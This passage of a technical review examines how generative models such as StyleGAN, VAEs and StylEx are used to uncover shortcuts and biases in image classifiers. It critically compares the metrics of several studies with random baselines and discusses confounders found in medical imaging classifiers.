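To test how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders with six unsupervised methods on seven data sets, most of them simple images with known attributes. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point of training. None of the label-free measures they tried reliably identified the better models. A researcher without labels may therefore be unable to tell whether a training run has separated the attributes.

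### What the theorem does not imply for StyleGAN

The theorem rules out a guarantee that unsupervised methods will work on arbitrary generators. They may still work on StyleGAN, since a particular generator may have structure that a method can exploit, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, GANSpace found a fairly clean gender direction.

A researcher who studies StyleGAN also has more information than the theorem assumes, because they have access to the generator. Two generators can produce the same images with different weights, and SeFa could return different directions for them. A search can therefore use the weights to prefer some directions to others, but those directions may not match the attributes people would name.

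The theorem covers the independent random numbers in Z space, but it does not automatically cover W space, where the coordinates may be dependent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent coordinates but did not prove it. Härkönen and colleagues found that W's principal coordinates are nearly independent. Any two share at most 0.3 bits of information, while each contains 6.9 to 8.7 bits.

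These coordinates are not exactly normally distributed, which could help ICA, because it can recover independent attributes that combine linearly if their distributions are not normal. However, the departures from normality are small, so they give ICA little information for separating the attributes. Attributes such as gender and earrings are also correlated in photographs, so a method that looks for independent components may not separate them.

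The ambiguity remains when the search uses the classifier. In the hair-length example, the non-gender part of the logit is 1·earrings + 0.75·hair, which can also be written as 1.25 times a single attribute, 0.8·earrings + 0.6·hair. Both descriptions give the same gradient, so an optimized direction can show that the classifier responds to the combined change, but not whether it relies on one attribute or two.

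## Which search did better in a direct comparison?

Li and Xu come closest to a direct comparison. In three experiments, they tested their guided search against existing lists of unsupervised directions, using classifiers with planted biases, ordinary gender classifiers, and classifiers of objects and scenes. Their search had the best average on their main measure for both planted biases and faces, and participants found its traversals easier to name. With planted biases, however, its advantage came from staying away from the target attribute, and it came no closer to the bias than a random direction would.

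### Planted biases

For the planted-bias experiment, Li and Xu used two sets of simple images whose attributes are all known. SmallNORB contains photographs of toys that vary in four attributes, including category, lighting and viewing angle. dSprites contains plain figures that vary in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

For each pair of attributes, they trained a classifier to predict one, the target, on images in which the other, the bias, matched it 90% of the time. If shape was the target and size the bias, for example, 90% of the hearts might be large and 90% of the other shapes small. The classifier could then use size as a shortcut for predicting shape.

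The generators were five types of variational autoencoder (VAE), each with a latent code of 10 numbers and trained on images without the skew. Four attributes give 12 ordered pairs of target and bias, and five attributes give 20, so the five generators make 160 combinations. Li and Xu count 480 settings in total, three times as many, perhaps because they count each of the three methods separately.

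One ready-made list contained the VAE's own coordinates, because most of these VAEs are designed to put each attribute on a separate coordinate. The other contained directions learned with the Hessian Penalty, which penalizes directions that alter one another's effects. From each list, Li and Xu removed the direction nearest the target and chose the remaining direction with the highest total variation.

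They then measured the angle between each selected direction and two reference directions fitted with labels, one for the planted bias and one for the target. An absolute cosine of 1 means two directions are parallel, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The main measure is the cosine to the bias minus the cosine to the target, so a perfect result would score 1.

| Images | Search | Cosine to bias | Cosine to target | Difference | Settings led | Total variation |
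|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | VAE coordinates | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 16.67% | 0.15 |
| SmallNORB | Hessian Penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 31.67% | 0.14 |
| SmallNORB | Guided | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 51.67% | 0.13 |
| dSprites | VAE coordinates | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 22% | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Hessian Penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 41% | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Guided | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 37% | 0.07 |

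The guided search had the best average difference on both collections, but the Hessian Penalty led in slightly more settings on dSprites. All the differences were far below 1 and varied a lot between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for every method. A cosine of 0.23 corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees, so even on SmallNORB the typical guided direction was much closer to perpendicular to the bias than parallel to it.

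The guided search also produced no more total variation than the lists, although total variation is its objective. On SmallNORB, the orthogonality penalty may explain this, since the search reached 0.15 without it. On dSprites, the search stayed at 0.07 even without the penalty, while the VAE coordinates reached 0.09. Because the search can choose any direction, including those coordinates, gradient descent must often have failed to find the best one.

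### Comparison with a random direction

Li and Xu did not test random directions, but it is possible to calculate how well they would do. In n dimensions, the expected absolute cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is

E|cos| = Γ(n/2) / (√π · Γ((n + 1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πn))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the 10 dimensions of these VAEs, the result is 0.26.

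No method reached 0.26 for the bias on either dataset. The guided search scored 0.23 on SmallNORB, which is about chance level, and 0.17 on dSprites, which is clearly lower. Its cosines to the target, where lower is better, were 0.10 and 0.13, also well below 0.26. The search therefore avoided the target, but these averages show no sign that it moved toward the bias.

A direction can score well on the main measure, its cosine similarity to the bias minus its cosine similarity to the target, just by avoiding the target. A random direction made exactly perpendicular to the target would have a similarity of 0 to the target and an expected similarity of 0.27 to the bias. Its expected score of 0.27 would be more than twice the guided search's 0.12 on SmallNORB, even though it uses no information about the classifier.

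This yardstick treats all latent dimensions as equivalent, but they probably are not. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* that a VAE with more dimensions than it needs leaves the extra ones unused. SmallNORB has four attributes and dSprites has five, so some of the 10 dimensions may have little or no effect.

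A low cosine can understate how similar two traversals look. If a generator ignores its second coordinate, moving along (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8) changes the same attribute by different amounts, even though the cosine between the two directions is only 0.6. Unused dimensions can also raise the cosine expected by chance. If only five dimensions affected the images and a search stayed within them, a random direction would have an expected cosine of 0.38 with an attribute direction in those five dimensions.

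The example traversals suggest that cosines don't fully measure how well a direction changes the biased attribute. In one dSprites setting, the classifier predicted horizontal position and the planted bias was shape. The guided traversal turned a heart into an ellipse, as it should, while the lists' traversals rotated or moved the object. Yet the guided direction's cosine to the shape direction was only 0.05, compared with 0.08 for each list. The total variation was only 0.01, so the change in shape barely affected the classifier's predictions.

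### Where the guided search gets its advantage

Li and Xu also varied parts of the SmallNORB experiment one at a time. The results for the guided search suggest that its advantage comes from the orthogonality penalty.

| Guided search on SmallNORB | Cosine to bias | Cosine to target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| No orthogonality penalty | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
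| Penalty for the target only | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Hessian Penalty added to the loss | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Generator trained on skewed images | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Classifier trained with 75% skew | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Classifier trained with 99% skew | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Without the orthogonality penalty, the guided search and the Hessian Penalty both had a difference of −0.02, so access to the classifier's gradients alone gave the guided search no measurable advantage.

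The penalty also gave the guided search more information than was used to make the lists. In the standard version, it steered the search away from the target and from every other attribute except the planted bias. Only the information about the target mattered, because the search did slightly better when the penalty covered the target alone. For the lists, Li and Xu used the target direction only to delete one entry from each. They could instead have subtracted the target component from every entry before scoring it, which would have made all the listed directions perpendicular to the target too. A list corrected this way might have matched the guided search.

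When the skew in the classifier's training data increased from 75% to 99%, the cosine to the bias rose only from 0.23 to 0.25. Li and Xu conclude that the bias is easier to find at higher skew. But such a small rise is harder to explain if the search was locating the bias, because the shortcut is much more useful to a classifier trained with 99% skew, which should make the bias easier to find.

Li and Xu trained the generator on skewed images to test whether the penalty could hide a bias closely tied to the target. With these generators, the average difference fell from 0.05 to −0.01 for the list of VAE coordinates and from −0.02 to −0.04 for the Hessian Penalty list, while the guided search stayed at 0.11 and led in 60% of settings. Li and Xu take this as evidence that their search can still find the bias. But its cosine to the bias, 0.24, is still no better than chance, so the result mainly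 shows that the search continued to avoid the target.

### Gender classifiers without a planted bias

Li and Xu then tested two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality face photographs. They planted no bias this time, because they wanted to find the biases the classifiers had already learned. They searched the W space of two StyleGAN generators, one trained on FFHQ and one on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. The Hessian Penalty was the only baseline.

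Nobody knew which attributes these classifiers relied on, so Li and Xu needed a substitute for the correct answer. They took labeled directions for age, smiling, eyeglasses and pose, measured the classifier's total variation along each, and chose the attribute with the highest value. They call this attribute the "pseudo-ground-truth", and in the examples they show, it is pose.

| Classifier | Generator | Cosine to pseudo-ground-truth, guided | Cosine to pseudo-ground-truth, Hessian Penalty | Total variation, guided | Total variation, Hessian Penalty | Total variation of the pseudo-ground-truth |
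|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA-HQ | 0.07 | 0.0007 | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| FFHQ | CelebA-HQ | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| FFHQ | FFHQ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The guided search scored better on the main measure in all four settings, partly because its directions had cosines of 0.004 or less with the gender direction. In the setting where both methods had a cosine of 0.06 with the pseudo-ground-truth, the guided search scored better only because its direction was less aligned with gender.

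Cosines are lower in this experiment because W space has 512 dimensions, where a random direction has an expected absolute cosine of 0.035. The guided search's 0.28 is far too high to be plausibly due to chance. Its other three values are closer to what chance would produce, since a random direction would reach 0.07 about 11% of the time and 0.05 about 26% of the time.

When Li and Xu repeated the search with the FFHQ generator from three different starting points, the average cosine was 0.08 for both classifiers. This is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that the search tends slightly toward the pseudo-ground-truth, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees.

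The choice of pseudo-ground-truth also favors the guided search. Li and Xu used the attribute with the highest total variation, which is the quantity their search maximizes. The Hessian Penalty directions were learned for a different purpose, and total variation was used only to choose among them. If the classifier relied most on an attribute outside the four candidates, such as hair length, a search that correctly found that attribute would score low.

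Total variation is more informative here than the cosines. In every setting, the guided directions changed the classifiers' predictions 2 to 16 times as much as the Hessian Penalty directions did. They also changed the predictions more than the best of the four labeled attributes did. The guided directions were almost perpendicular to the gender direction, so the classifiers probably responded to something other than gender, although this depends on how well the gender direction captures gender.

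The number of dimensions may explain why the guided search had this advantage on faces but not on the simple images. A short list of directions can cover much of a 10-dimensional space, but in 512 dimensions most directions on a list may have little effect on the classifier. The guided search uses the gradient to find changes that affect the classifier. The faces and the simple images also differed in other ways, so this explanation is untested.

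It is also unclear how well the classifiers worked on these images. In three of the four settings, moving along the labeled gender direction changed the gender classifier's output less than moving along the pseudo-ground-truth did. In one Hessian Penalty traversal, the face visibly changed gender, but the predicted probability of "male" was 0.47 at both ends. The traversals may have been too short to change gender clearly, or the classifiers may not have transferred well to generated faces, which Li and Xu shrank from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 64 by 64.

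### Whether people could name the result

A researcher also has to recognize what a direction changes. Li and Xu asked ten people to name the most noticeable change in 80 traversals, without telling them which method had produced each one. Half showed faces, and the rest showed cats, towers, conference rooms or bedrooms.

For faces, the guided search had to avoid age, eyeglasses, pose and smiling as well as gender. To restrict the Hessian Penalty similarly, Li and Xu removed the directions on its list most similar to these attributes. The table below shows the attribute that participants named most often for the guided search and how often they named it for each method.

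| Images | Classifier and generator | Attribute | Guided | Hessian Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | FFHQ, CelebA-HQ | Baldness or hair length | 68% | 0% |
| Faces | FFHQ, FFHQ | Baldness or hair length | 52% | 4% |
| Faces | CelebA, CelebA-HQ | Age | 42% | 6% |
| Faces | CelebA, FFHQ | Lighting | 50% | 18% |
| Cats | ImageNet classifier | Shade of fur | 92% | 36% |
| Towers | Scene classifier | Whether it is the Eiffel Tower | 64% | 20% |
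| Conference rooms | Scene classifier | Layout | 86% | 52% |
| Bedrooms | Scene classifier | Number of beds | 56% | 24% |

Participants agreed more often about the guided traversals and were less likely to say that they couldn't tell what had changed. With towers, for example, they gave this answer 12% of the time for the guided search and 52% for the Hessian Penalty.

Baldness or hair length is an especially relevant result for a gender classifier. Li and Xu counted them as one attribute because the same direction changed baldness in men and hair length in women. In another setting, however, participants most often named age, which the search was supposed to avoid. Skin tone came second, at 36%, and Li and Xu suspect that the search had not fully separated it from age.

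Based on the numbers of traversals, each percentage for faces comes from ten people looking at about five traversals per method. The study also measures only how recognizable the changes are. If a traversal changes hair length clearly and lighting slightly, participants will name hair length even if the classifier responds only to lighting.

The object and scene results have no reference direction, so there is no way to check whether the search found the most important bias. They do show that the search can suggest attributes a researcher might not have thought of, such as the number of beds, which affects a bedroom classifier's output.

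### Unsupervised methods that Li and Xu did not test

Li and Xu's results show that, for faces, guided search beat one unsupervised method, the Hessian Penalty. They do not show that guided search beats unsupervised search in general, because Li and Xu did not test GANSpace's principal components, SeFa's eigenvectors, or the directions that Voynov and Babenko's method learns.

Another method might have been a stronger baseline. In Olson and colleagues' experiment, Voynov and Babenko's method was much better than the Hessian Penalty at finding hats, but worse at finding glasses.

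A better test would run all these methods in the same StyleGAN W space on classifiers with planted biases, remove the target component from every direction in the same way, and include random directions. The experiments compared here all date from 2021, and later head-to-head tests not covered here could give different results.

### Planted biases in DISSECT

Two other studies planted biases to test guided methods, but neither compared these methods with unsupervised directions that the classifier scored afterwards. The studies show what guided methods can find and, to some extent, which parts of those methods matter.

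*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2021) trains a generator using the classifier's signal to find several attributes at once. The generator receives an image, an attribute number k and a desired classifier output α. It edits the image so that the classifier returns α, using a different kind of change for each k. To keep the changes distinct, a second network has to identify k from the original and edited images, much as the reconstructor does in Voynov and Babenko's method.

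Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared DISSECT mainly with Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier method that learns a single series of changes, and with a version of it that they modified to learn several. The modified version lacked the network that DISSECT uses to keep the changes distinct, so comparing the two shows what that network adds.

In one test, a classifier had to recognize images in which the object was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT learned one change for the object and one for the floor. The modified baseline could also learn two changes, but it learned the same one twice. Both methods could change the classifier's output, but only DISSECT revealed both features that affected it.

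A more realistic test used drawings of skin lesions. A lesion counted as melanoma, a skin cancer, if it was asymmetrical, large or multicolored, or had jagged borders. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also added surgical markings more often to the melanoma images, because researchers have found that dermatology classifiers rely on them. DISSECT learned four changes, for color, diameter, asymmetry and border, and a fifth that captured the surgical markings but combined them with color.

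The third test used a smile classifier trained on CelebA images in which everyone who smiled had blond hair or bangs, and everyone else had dark hair and no bangs. One of DISSECT's two changes mainly made hair blond, and the other tended to add bangs. A separate network correctly identified which change had produced an edited face 95% of the time, compared with 19% for the modified baseline. The two methods were almost equally good at producing the requested classifier output, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.86.

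Example images are the only evidence that DISSECT recovered the planted biases. Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored how distinct the changes were, but not how often each one altered blond hair, bangs or surgical markings. They also set the number of changes to two for the smile classifier, matching the two planted biases. A researcher investigating a real classifier would not know how many biases to look for.

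The smile test was also easier than Li and Xu's experiment in one respect. Hair predicted smiling perfectly in the training images, compared with 90% in Li and Xu's skewed data, so the classifier could have ignored the mouth. DISSECT doesn't penalize changes to the target attribute, so if the classifier had relied on both the mouth and the hair, one of the two changes might have just added a smile.

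The other baselines included VAEs designed to separate attributes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues added a loss term that trains some of the VAE's coordinates to affect the classifier, so these baselines were not unsupervised. On the images of colored objects, several learned changes that a separate network could easily tell apart, with up to 100% accuracy. However, moving along these coordinates rarely produced the requested classifier output. Directions that are easy to tell apart may therefore have little to do with what a classifier uses.

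### Planted biases in DiVE

DiVE, a method by Rodríguez and colleagues, first trains a VAE on unlabeled images without using the classifier. It then uses the classifier's gradients to find several small changes to an image's latent code, each of which changes the prediction in a different way. DiVE finds these changes separately for each image, so it does not return a direction that applies to all images.

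To test whether DiVE detects a planted bias, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on a version of CelebA in which the men smiled and the women did not. They edited faces until the classifier's prediction changed, then used a separate network to check whether the face's gender had also changed. They repeated this with a classifier trained on data without the bias. The table gives the share of edited faces whose gender changed.

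| Smile classifier | New prediction | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Biased | Not smiling | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Unbiased | Not smiling | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

xGEM+ is a simpler gradient search in the latent space of an autoencoder. All three methods changed gender more often when the classifier was biased, so each of them detected the bias to some degree. DiVE showed the largest increase for the "not smiling" prediction, from 0.07 to 0.36, and xGEM+ the largest for "smiling", from 0.13 to 0.29.

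Rodríguez and colleagues compare these shares with a measure of the true bias, the difference in the classifier's accuracy between men and women. This difference was 0.75 for smiling and 0.67 for not smiling. By this standard, every method greatly underestimated the bias, but there is no reason for a difference in accuracy to match the share of edits that change gender.

DiVE also has a way of avoiding the trivial solution that needs no labels for the target. It calculates the Fisher information matrix

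F = E[∇ ln p(y|z) · ∇ ln p(y|z)ᵀ]

where p(y|z) is the classifier's probability for label y, given the image with latent code z, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. Each diagonal entry shows how strongly one latent coordinate affects the prediction. Since the most influential coordinates probably control the target attribute, DiVE can keep them fixed and look for changes elsewhere. A more elaborate version uses the whole matrix to group coordinates that affect the prediction together, then restricts each change to one group.

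This assumption can fail when the classifier is biased, which is when it matters most. If the classifier relied on hair more than on the mouth, the most influential coordinates would control hair, and keeping them fixed would hide the bias. DiVE partly guards against this by restricting different changes to different coordinates, so at least one change may still alter the hair.

Rodríguez and colleagues call an edit non-trivial if it changes the classifier's prediction while a separate network still assigns the original label. For a classifier that predicts whether a face looks young, the share of non-trivial edits was 5% for Progressive Exaggeration, 19% for xGEM+, 44% for DiVE and 51% for the version of DiVE that groups coordinates. Giving xGEM+ a VAE with better-separated attributes raised its share from 19% to 35%. That gain is larger than the one from grouping coordinates in DiVE, so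 part of DiVE's success comes from its generator, which was trained without the classifier.

They also compared coordinates chosen with the Fisher information against coordinates chosen at random, a direct test of whether the classifier helps to decide where to search. The coordinates chosen with the Fisher information did better in their automatic test, on both faces and images of letters. For the letters, they had tied each character to its own set of fonts, and DiVE found changes that fooled the classifier without altering the character, even when the VAE had been trained on different characters.

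The advantage was much smaller when 20 people judged edited faces. They disagreed with the classifier's new prediction for 38.4% of the edits with xGEM+, 38.9% with random coordinates, 40.6% with Fisher information and 41.9% when DiVE also grouped the coordinates. The edits started from only 160 images, so differences this small could be due to chance. The people's answers also correlated only weakly with the separate network's (0.17 to 0.37), which casts doubt on the larger differences in the automatic test.

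## Does the generator have to be trained with the classifier?

A search can find only attributes that the generator produces. A standard StyleGAN2 learns to make images that look real, but it can leave out small details that a classifier depends on, such as a few pale spots on a retina. StylEx, the system from *Explaining in Style*, addresses this by using the classifier during the generator's training. In the paper's experiments, this made almost no difference for faces but a large difference where the classifier depended on subtle details.

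### How StylEx trains the generator

StylEx replaces the eight-layer network that normally supplies StyleGAN2's W codes with an encoder E. The classifier C is already finished, and its weights stay fixed. For each training image x, the system does the following:

1. The classifier returns its output C(x).
2. The encoder converts the image into a code w = E(x).
3. The system attaches C(x) to w, and each layer of the generator computes its style parameters from the combined list.
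4. The generator produces a reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the generator to reduce a loss, while the discriminator learns to tell reconstructions from real images.

In step 3, the style parameters s of a layer are

s = A_w·w + A_c·C(x) + b

where A_w and A_c are matrices of weights and b is a constant vector. The classifier's output therefore enters the StyleSpace channels directly, which should lead more of them to control features that matter to the classifier.

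The loss has four parts:

L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is the usual contest with the discriminator, and L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the effects of latent steps even. The reconstruction loss is

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁

The first term compares the pixels of the two images. LPIPS compares their features in an image-recognition network, which matches human judgments of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The last term compares the encoder's codes for the two images.

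The classifier loss compares the classifier's output on the reconstruction with its output on the original:

L_cls = Σ_y C_y(x′) · log[C_y(x′) / C_y(x)]

where C_y is the probability of label y. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two outputs are identical. Suppose the classifier gives a spotted leaf a 0.90 probability of being sick. If the reconstruction leaves out the spots and the probability falls to 0.20, the loss is 1.36. If the reconstruction keeps them and the probability is 0.85, the loss is only 0.01.

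The reconstruction loss alone might not preserve the spots. A 10 by 10 pixel spot covers 0.04% of a 512 by 512 image, so leaving it out barely changes the pixel comparison. The classifier loss penalizes the omission however small the spot is.

It also has a weakness, because it rewards anything that produces the right classifier output. Neural networks can respond strongly to slight image changes that people cannot interpret, so the generator could in principle learn to add those instead of spots. The other losses discourage this but do not rule it out, so someone has to check the edited images.

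### Separating the search from the training

*Explaining in Style* compared three ways of choosing StyleSpace channels, using classifiers that were all at least 95% accurate:

- **Label-based selection on a standard StyleGAN2.** This adapts the method of Wu and colleagues. It picks the channels whose values differ most between the classes, without testing whether changing them affects the classifier.
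- **AttFind on a standard StyleGAN2.** AttFind changes each channel and picks those that most affect the classifier's output.
- **AttFind on a StylEx generator.** This is the full system.

The researchers changed up to ten of the chosen channels in each of 1,000 random images and counted how often the predicted class flipped. The last two columns below give the differences in percentage points.

| Classifier | Label-based, standard generator | AttFind, standard generator | AttFind, StylEx generator | Gain from AttFind | Gain from training |
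|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 68.4 | 0.5 |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 76.1 | 0.9 |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% | 43.6 | 33.0 |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0 | 100 |

For the two face classifiers, nearly all of the improvement comes from AttFind. Training adds less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance with 1,000 images. A generator trained without the gender classifier can therefore flip its predictions about as well, as long as the search measures each channel's effect on the classifier. Label-based selection doesn't measure this effect, so it can pick channels that differ between the classes but barely influence the prediction.

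However, the two generators could have reached equal flip rates by changing different attributes. For example, the ten channels from the standard generator might control hair and makeup, while those from StylEx control eyebrows and beards.

### When the generator leaves out the cue

The retina classifier detects diabetic macular edema (DME), a swelling of the central retina. When the researchers trained a generator on retinal photographs without the classifier, its images were all in the "healthy" class. The generator had nothing that AttFind could adjust to make a retina look diseased, and the flip rate was zero.

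With StylEx, changing ten channels flipped the classifier's decision on every image. The *Explaining in Style* project page labels the top two "exudates" and "cotton wool", deposits and pale patches that doctors associate with diabetic damage to the retina. So the training seems to have restored visible signs of disease, at least in the leading channels, instead of only adding patterns that people cannot see.

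The results for leaves and wild cats are less extreme. A standard generator produced enough signs of leaf disease to flip the classifier's decision on 58.2% of the images, and StylEx raised this to 91.2%. For wild cats, AttFind helped little until the generator was trained with the classifier. The researchers attribute the large gains for leaves and retinas to subtle cues confined to small areas, which a GAN is less likely to capture on its own.

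The 25% flip rate in the table is partly a result of the ten-attribute limit. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes are often too few to turn one into the other. With 40 attributes, the flip rate rose to 94%. The 25% is therefore poor evidence that the generator lacks the relevant features.

### What the comparison leaves open

Classifier-specific training gives the generator the classifier's output as an input and adds a classifier loss. The comparison removes both together, so it doesn't show which one matters. For retinas, supplying the output might be enough to prevent the collapse, because it specifies whether the generated eye should be healthy or diseased. Doctors' diagnoses might serve the same purpose. Testing this would require another generator that receives the diagnosis but not the classifier's output.

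The encoder's role is also unclear. *Explaining in Style* describes the middle condition both as a standard StyleGAN2 and as StylEx without its two classifier-related components. If that version had no encoder, part of the gain might come from training the generator to reconstruct real images.

All three conditions select single channels rather than optimizing a free direction, so the table does not show whether a search like Li and Xu's would need a classifier-trained generator. An optimized direction can combine hundreds of weak effects, and might flip far more than 18.9% of the wild cats on the standard generator. It would be much less likely to help with retinas, because the generator's images showed no disease. *Explaining in Style* compares StylEx with GANalyze's optimized direction, but only through example images for a lion and cheetah classifier.

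### Why a flipped label is not proof of reliance

A flip shows that the classifier responds to the edited image, but the same attribute may not decide its predictions on real photographs. For example, a channel might make glasses much thicker than any real pair, and the classifier might respond only to that exaggeration. The flip rate also counts the combined effect of up to ten changes. If two of them cause all the flips, the other eight are still listed as attributes that explain the classifier.

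Flip rates also count trivial solutions as successes. The 100% flip rate for retinas therefore shows that StylEx can generate the features the classifier uses, which is necessary but not sufficient for finding a bias.

The generator learned to reproduce this classifier's outputs during training, so its channels may be unusually effective at changing them. A high flip rate could partly result from this training.

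### Whether people could recognize the attributes

The researchers also tested whether people could understand the attributes, using the top six channels from each method. Participants saw two animations of one attribute on the left and two animations on the right, only one of which showed the same attribute. They had to pick the match, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

| Classifier | Label-based selection | StylEx |
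|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

To answer correctly, participants had to recognize that an attribute looked the same in different images and differed from the other attribute. StylEx did clearly better except on leaves. On leaves, label-based selection also produced recognizable changes, but these flipped only 14.6% of the predictions. People can therefore easily recognize an attribute that hardly affects the classifier.

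A separate group described the most prominent change in one to four words, this time only for faces, cats and dogs. For all but one of the StylEx channels, all the descriptions had a word in common. This was true of fewer than half of the channels chosen by label-based selection. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top channel of the age classifier. Putting on glasses does not make a person older, so this is a biased attribute.

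The study did not include channels that AttFind had selected from a standard generator, so its results do not show whether the clearer attributes came from the search or from the training. It also left out the retinas and wild cats, where training made the largest difference to the flip rates.

### Eight medical classifiers

Several of StylEx's developers later helped apply it to medicine. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) studied eight classifiers of external eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. For some tasks, such as predicting from a retinal photograph whether someone smokes, doctors do not know what to look for, so an explanation could reveal an unknown sign of disease or a flaw in the data.

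They aimed to include only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Four of the eight classifiers fell below 0.8, two of them by a wide margin. The table also shows how many attributes passed an automatic filter and how many the experts then discussed in detail.

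| Images | Prediction | AUC | Attributes that passed | Attributes discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| External eye | Poor blood sugar control | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| External eye | Low hemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Retina | Self-reported sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
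| Chest X-ray | Self-reported race (Black or not) | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

The filter differed from the original AttFind. The generators had 5,952 style channels, and Lang and colleagues discarded the 2,048 in the first two layers because these tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining channel up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and counted how often the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. A channel passed if this happened in about 10% of the images of both classes, or about 20% of one class. They adjusted these percentages by hand for each classifier to keep roughly ten attributes.

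Four standard deviations is a large step, so it may have distorted some of the edited images. Lang and colleagues partly guarded against this by dropping channels whose effects on the two classes were inconsistent, because they took that inconsistency as a sign of unrealistic images.

They also tested whether an attribute was related to age or sex. For most tasks, they gave the classifier extra outputs for age and sex and included these outputs in the generator's training. After selecting the channels that affected the main prediction, they measured how the same channels changed the predicted age and sex. The extra outputs share most of the classifier's network with the main one, so including them may also change which features the classifier learns. A researcher studying a finished classifier would probably need a separate network to predict age and sex.

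### How the experts reviewed the attributes

For each type of image, one expert first chose which attributes the panel would discuss, looking for changes that were clear, realistic and not redundant. Of the 42 attributes that had passed the filter, 15 remained. This made the panel's task manageable, but it could have removed the kind of strange cue that a search for bias is meant to find.

The chest X-ray panel had seven members, including a radiologist, machine learning engineers and social scientists. The panel for the two kinds of eye image had eight, including two ophthalmologists. The experts watched five animated examples of each attribute, along with the classifier's changing prediction. The clinicians described the visible change, and the social scientists then reviewed it with the clinicians' notes. All the experts went through the notes independently and searched the literature,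 then held a joint discussion in which they did not have to agree.

Several attributes matched what doctors already knew. The cataract classifier responded to spoke-shaped clouding of the lens and to a dimmer red reflection from the retina. Narrower arteries in the retina raised the predicted probability of high blood pressure, and an enlarged left heart chamber raised the predicted probability of an abnormal chest X-ray. Lang and colleagues treat such results as positive controls, meaning tests whose correct answer is known in advance. They show that the method can find real cues, but not how many it misses.

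### Eye makeup, exposure and other confounders

The classifier for low hemoglobin responded to thicker and denser eyeliner on the upper eyelid. Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and in this data set eyeliner probably indicated that the patient was a woman. The same channel also raised the classifier's predicted probability of "female", which supports this explanation. The panel advised correcting the problem before anyone considered using such a model.

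In chest X-rays, exposure affected the classifier's prediction of abnormality. Lang and colleagues attribute the effect to underexposure in their summary, but they describe darker, overexposed images in their detailed results. The panel suspected that portable equipment was the cause. Hospitals use it at the bedside for patients too sick to stand, and its image quality varies more. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize how the hospital took the X-ray instead of what was wrong with the patient.

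The race classifier predicted a lower probability that a patient was Black when the collarbones were higher, as they appear in bedside X-rays. This was consistent with the data set, in which 69% of Black patients' X-rays were of the type usual at the bedside, compared with 76% of White patients'. The panel had expected the opposite effect because Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalization rates, and it did not consider the matter settled.

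A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea, also unexpectedly lowered the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. The ring is associated with age, and blood sugar control tends to worsen with age. The photographs came from a screening program that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy.

Lang and colleagues caution that their method was not designed to establish causes. This applies most clearly to the panel's untested explanations, such as the link between eyeliner, sex and hemoglobin. The classifier's response to an edit is more direct evidence, but a channel that thickens eyeliner may also change something less noticeable. Experts could not describe or explain some of the changes.

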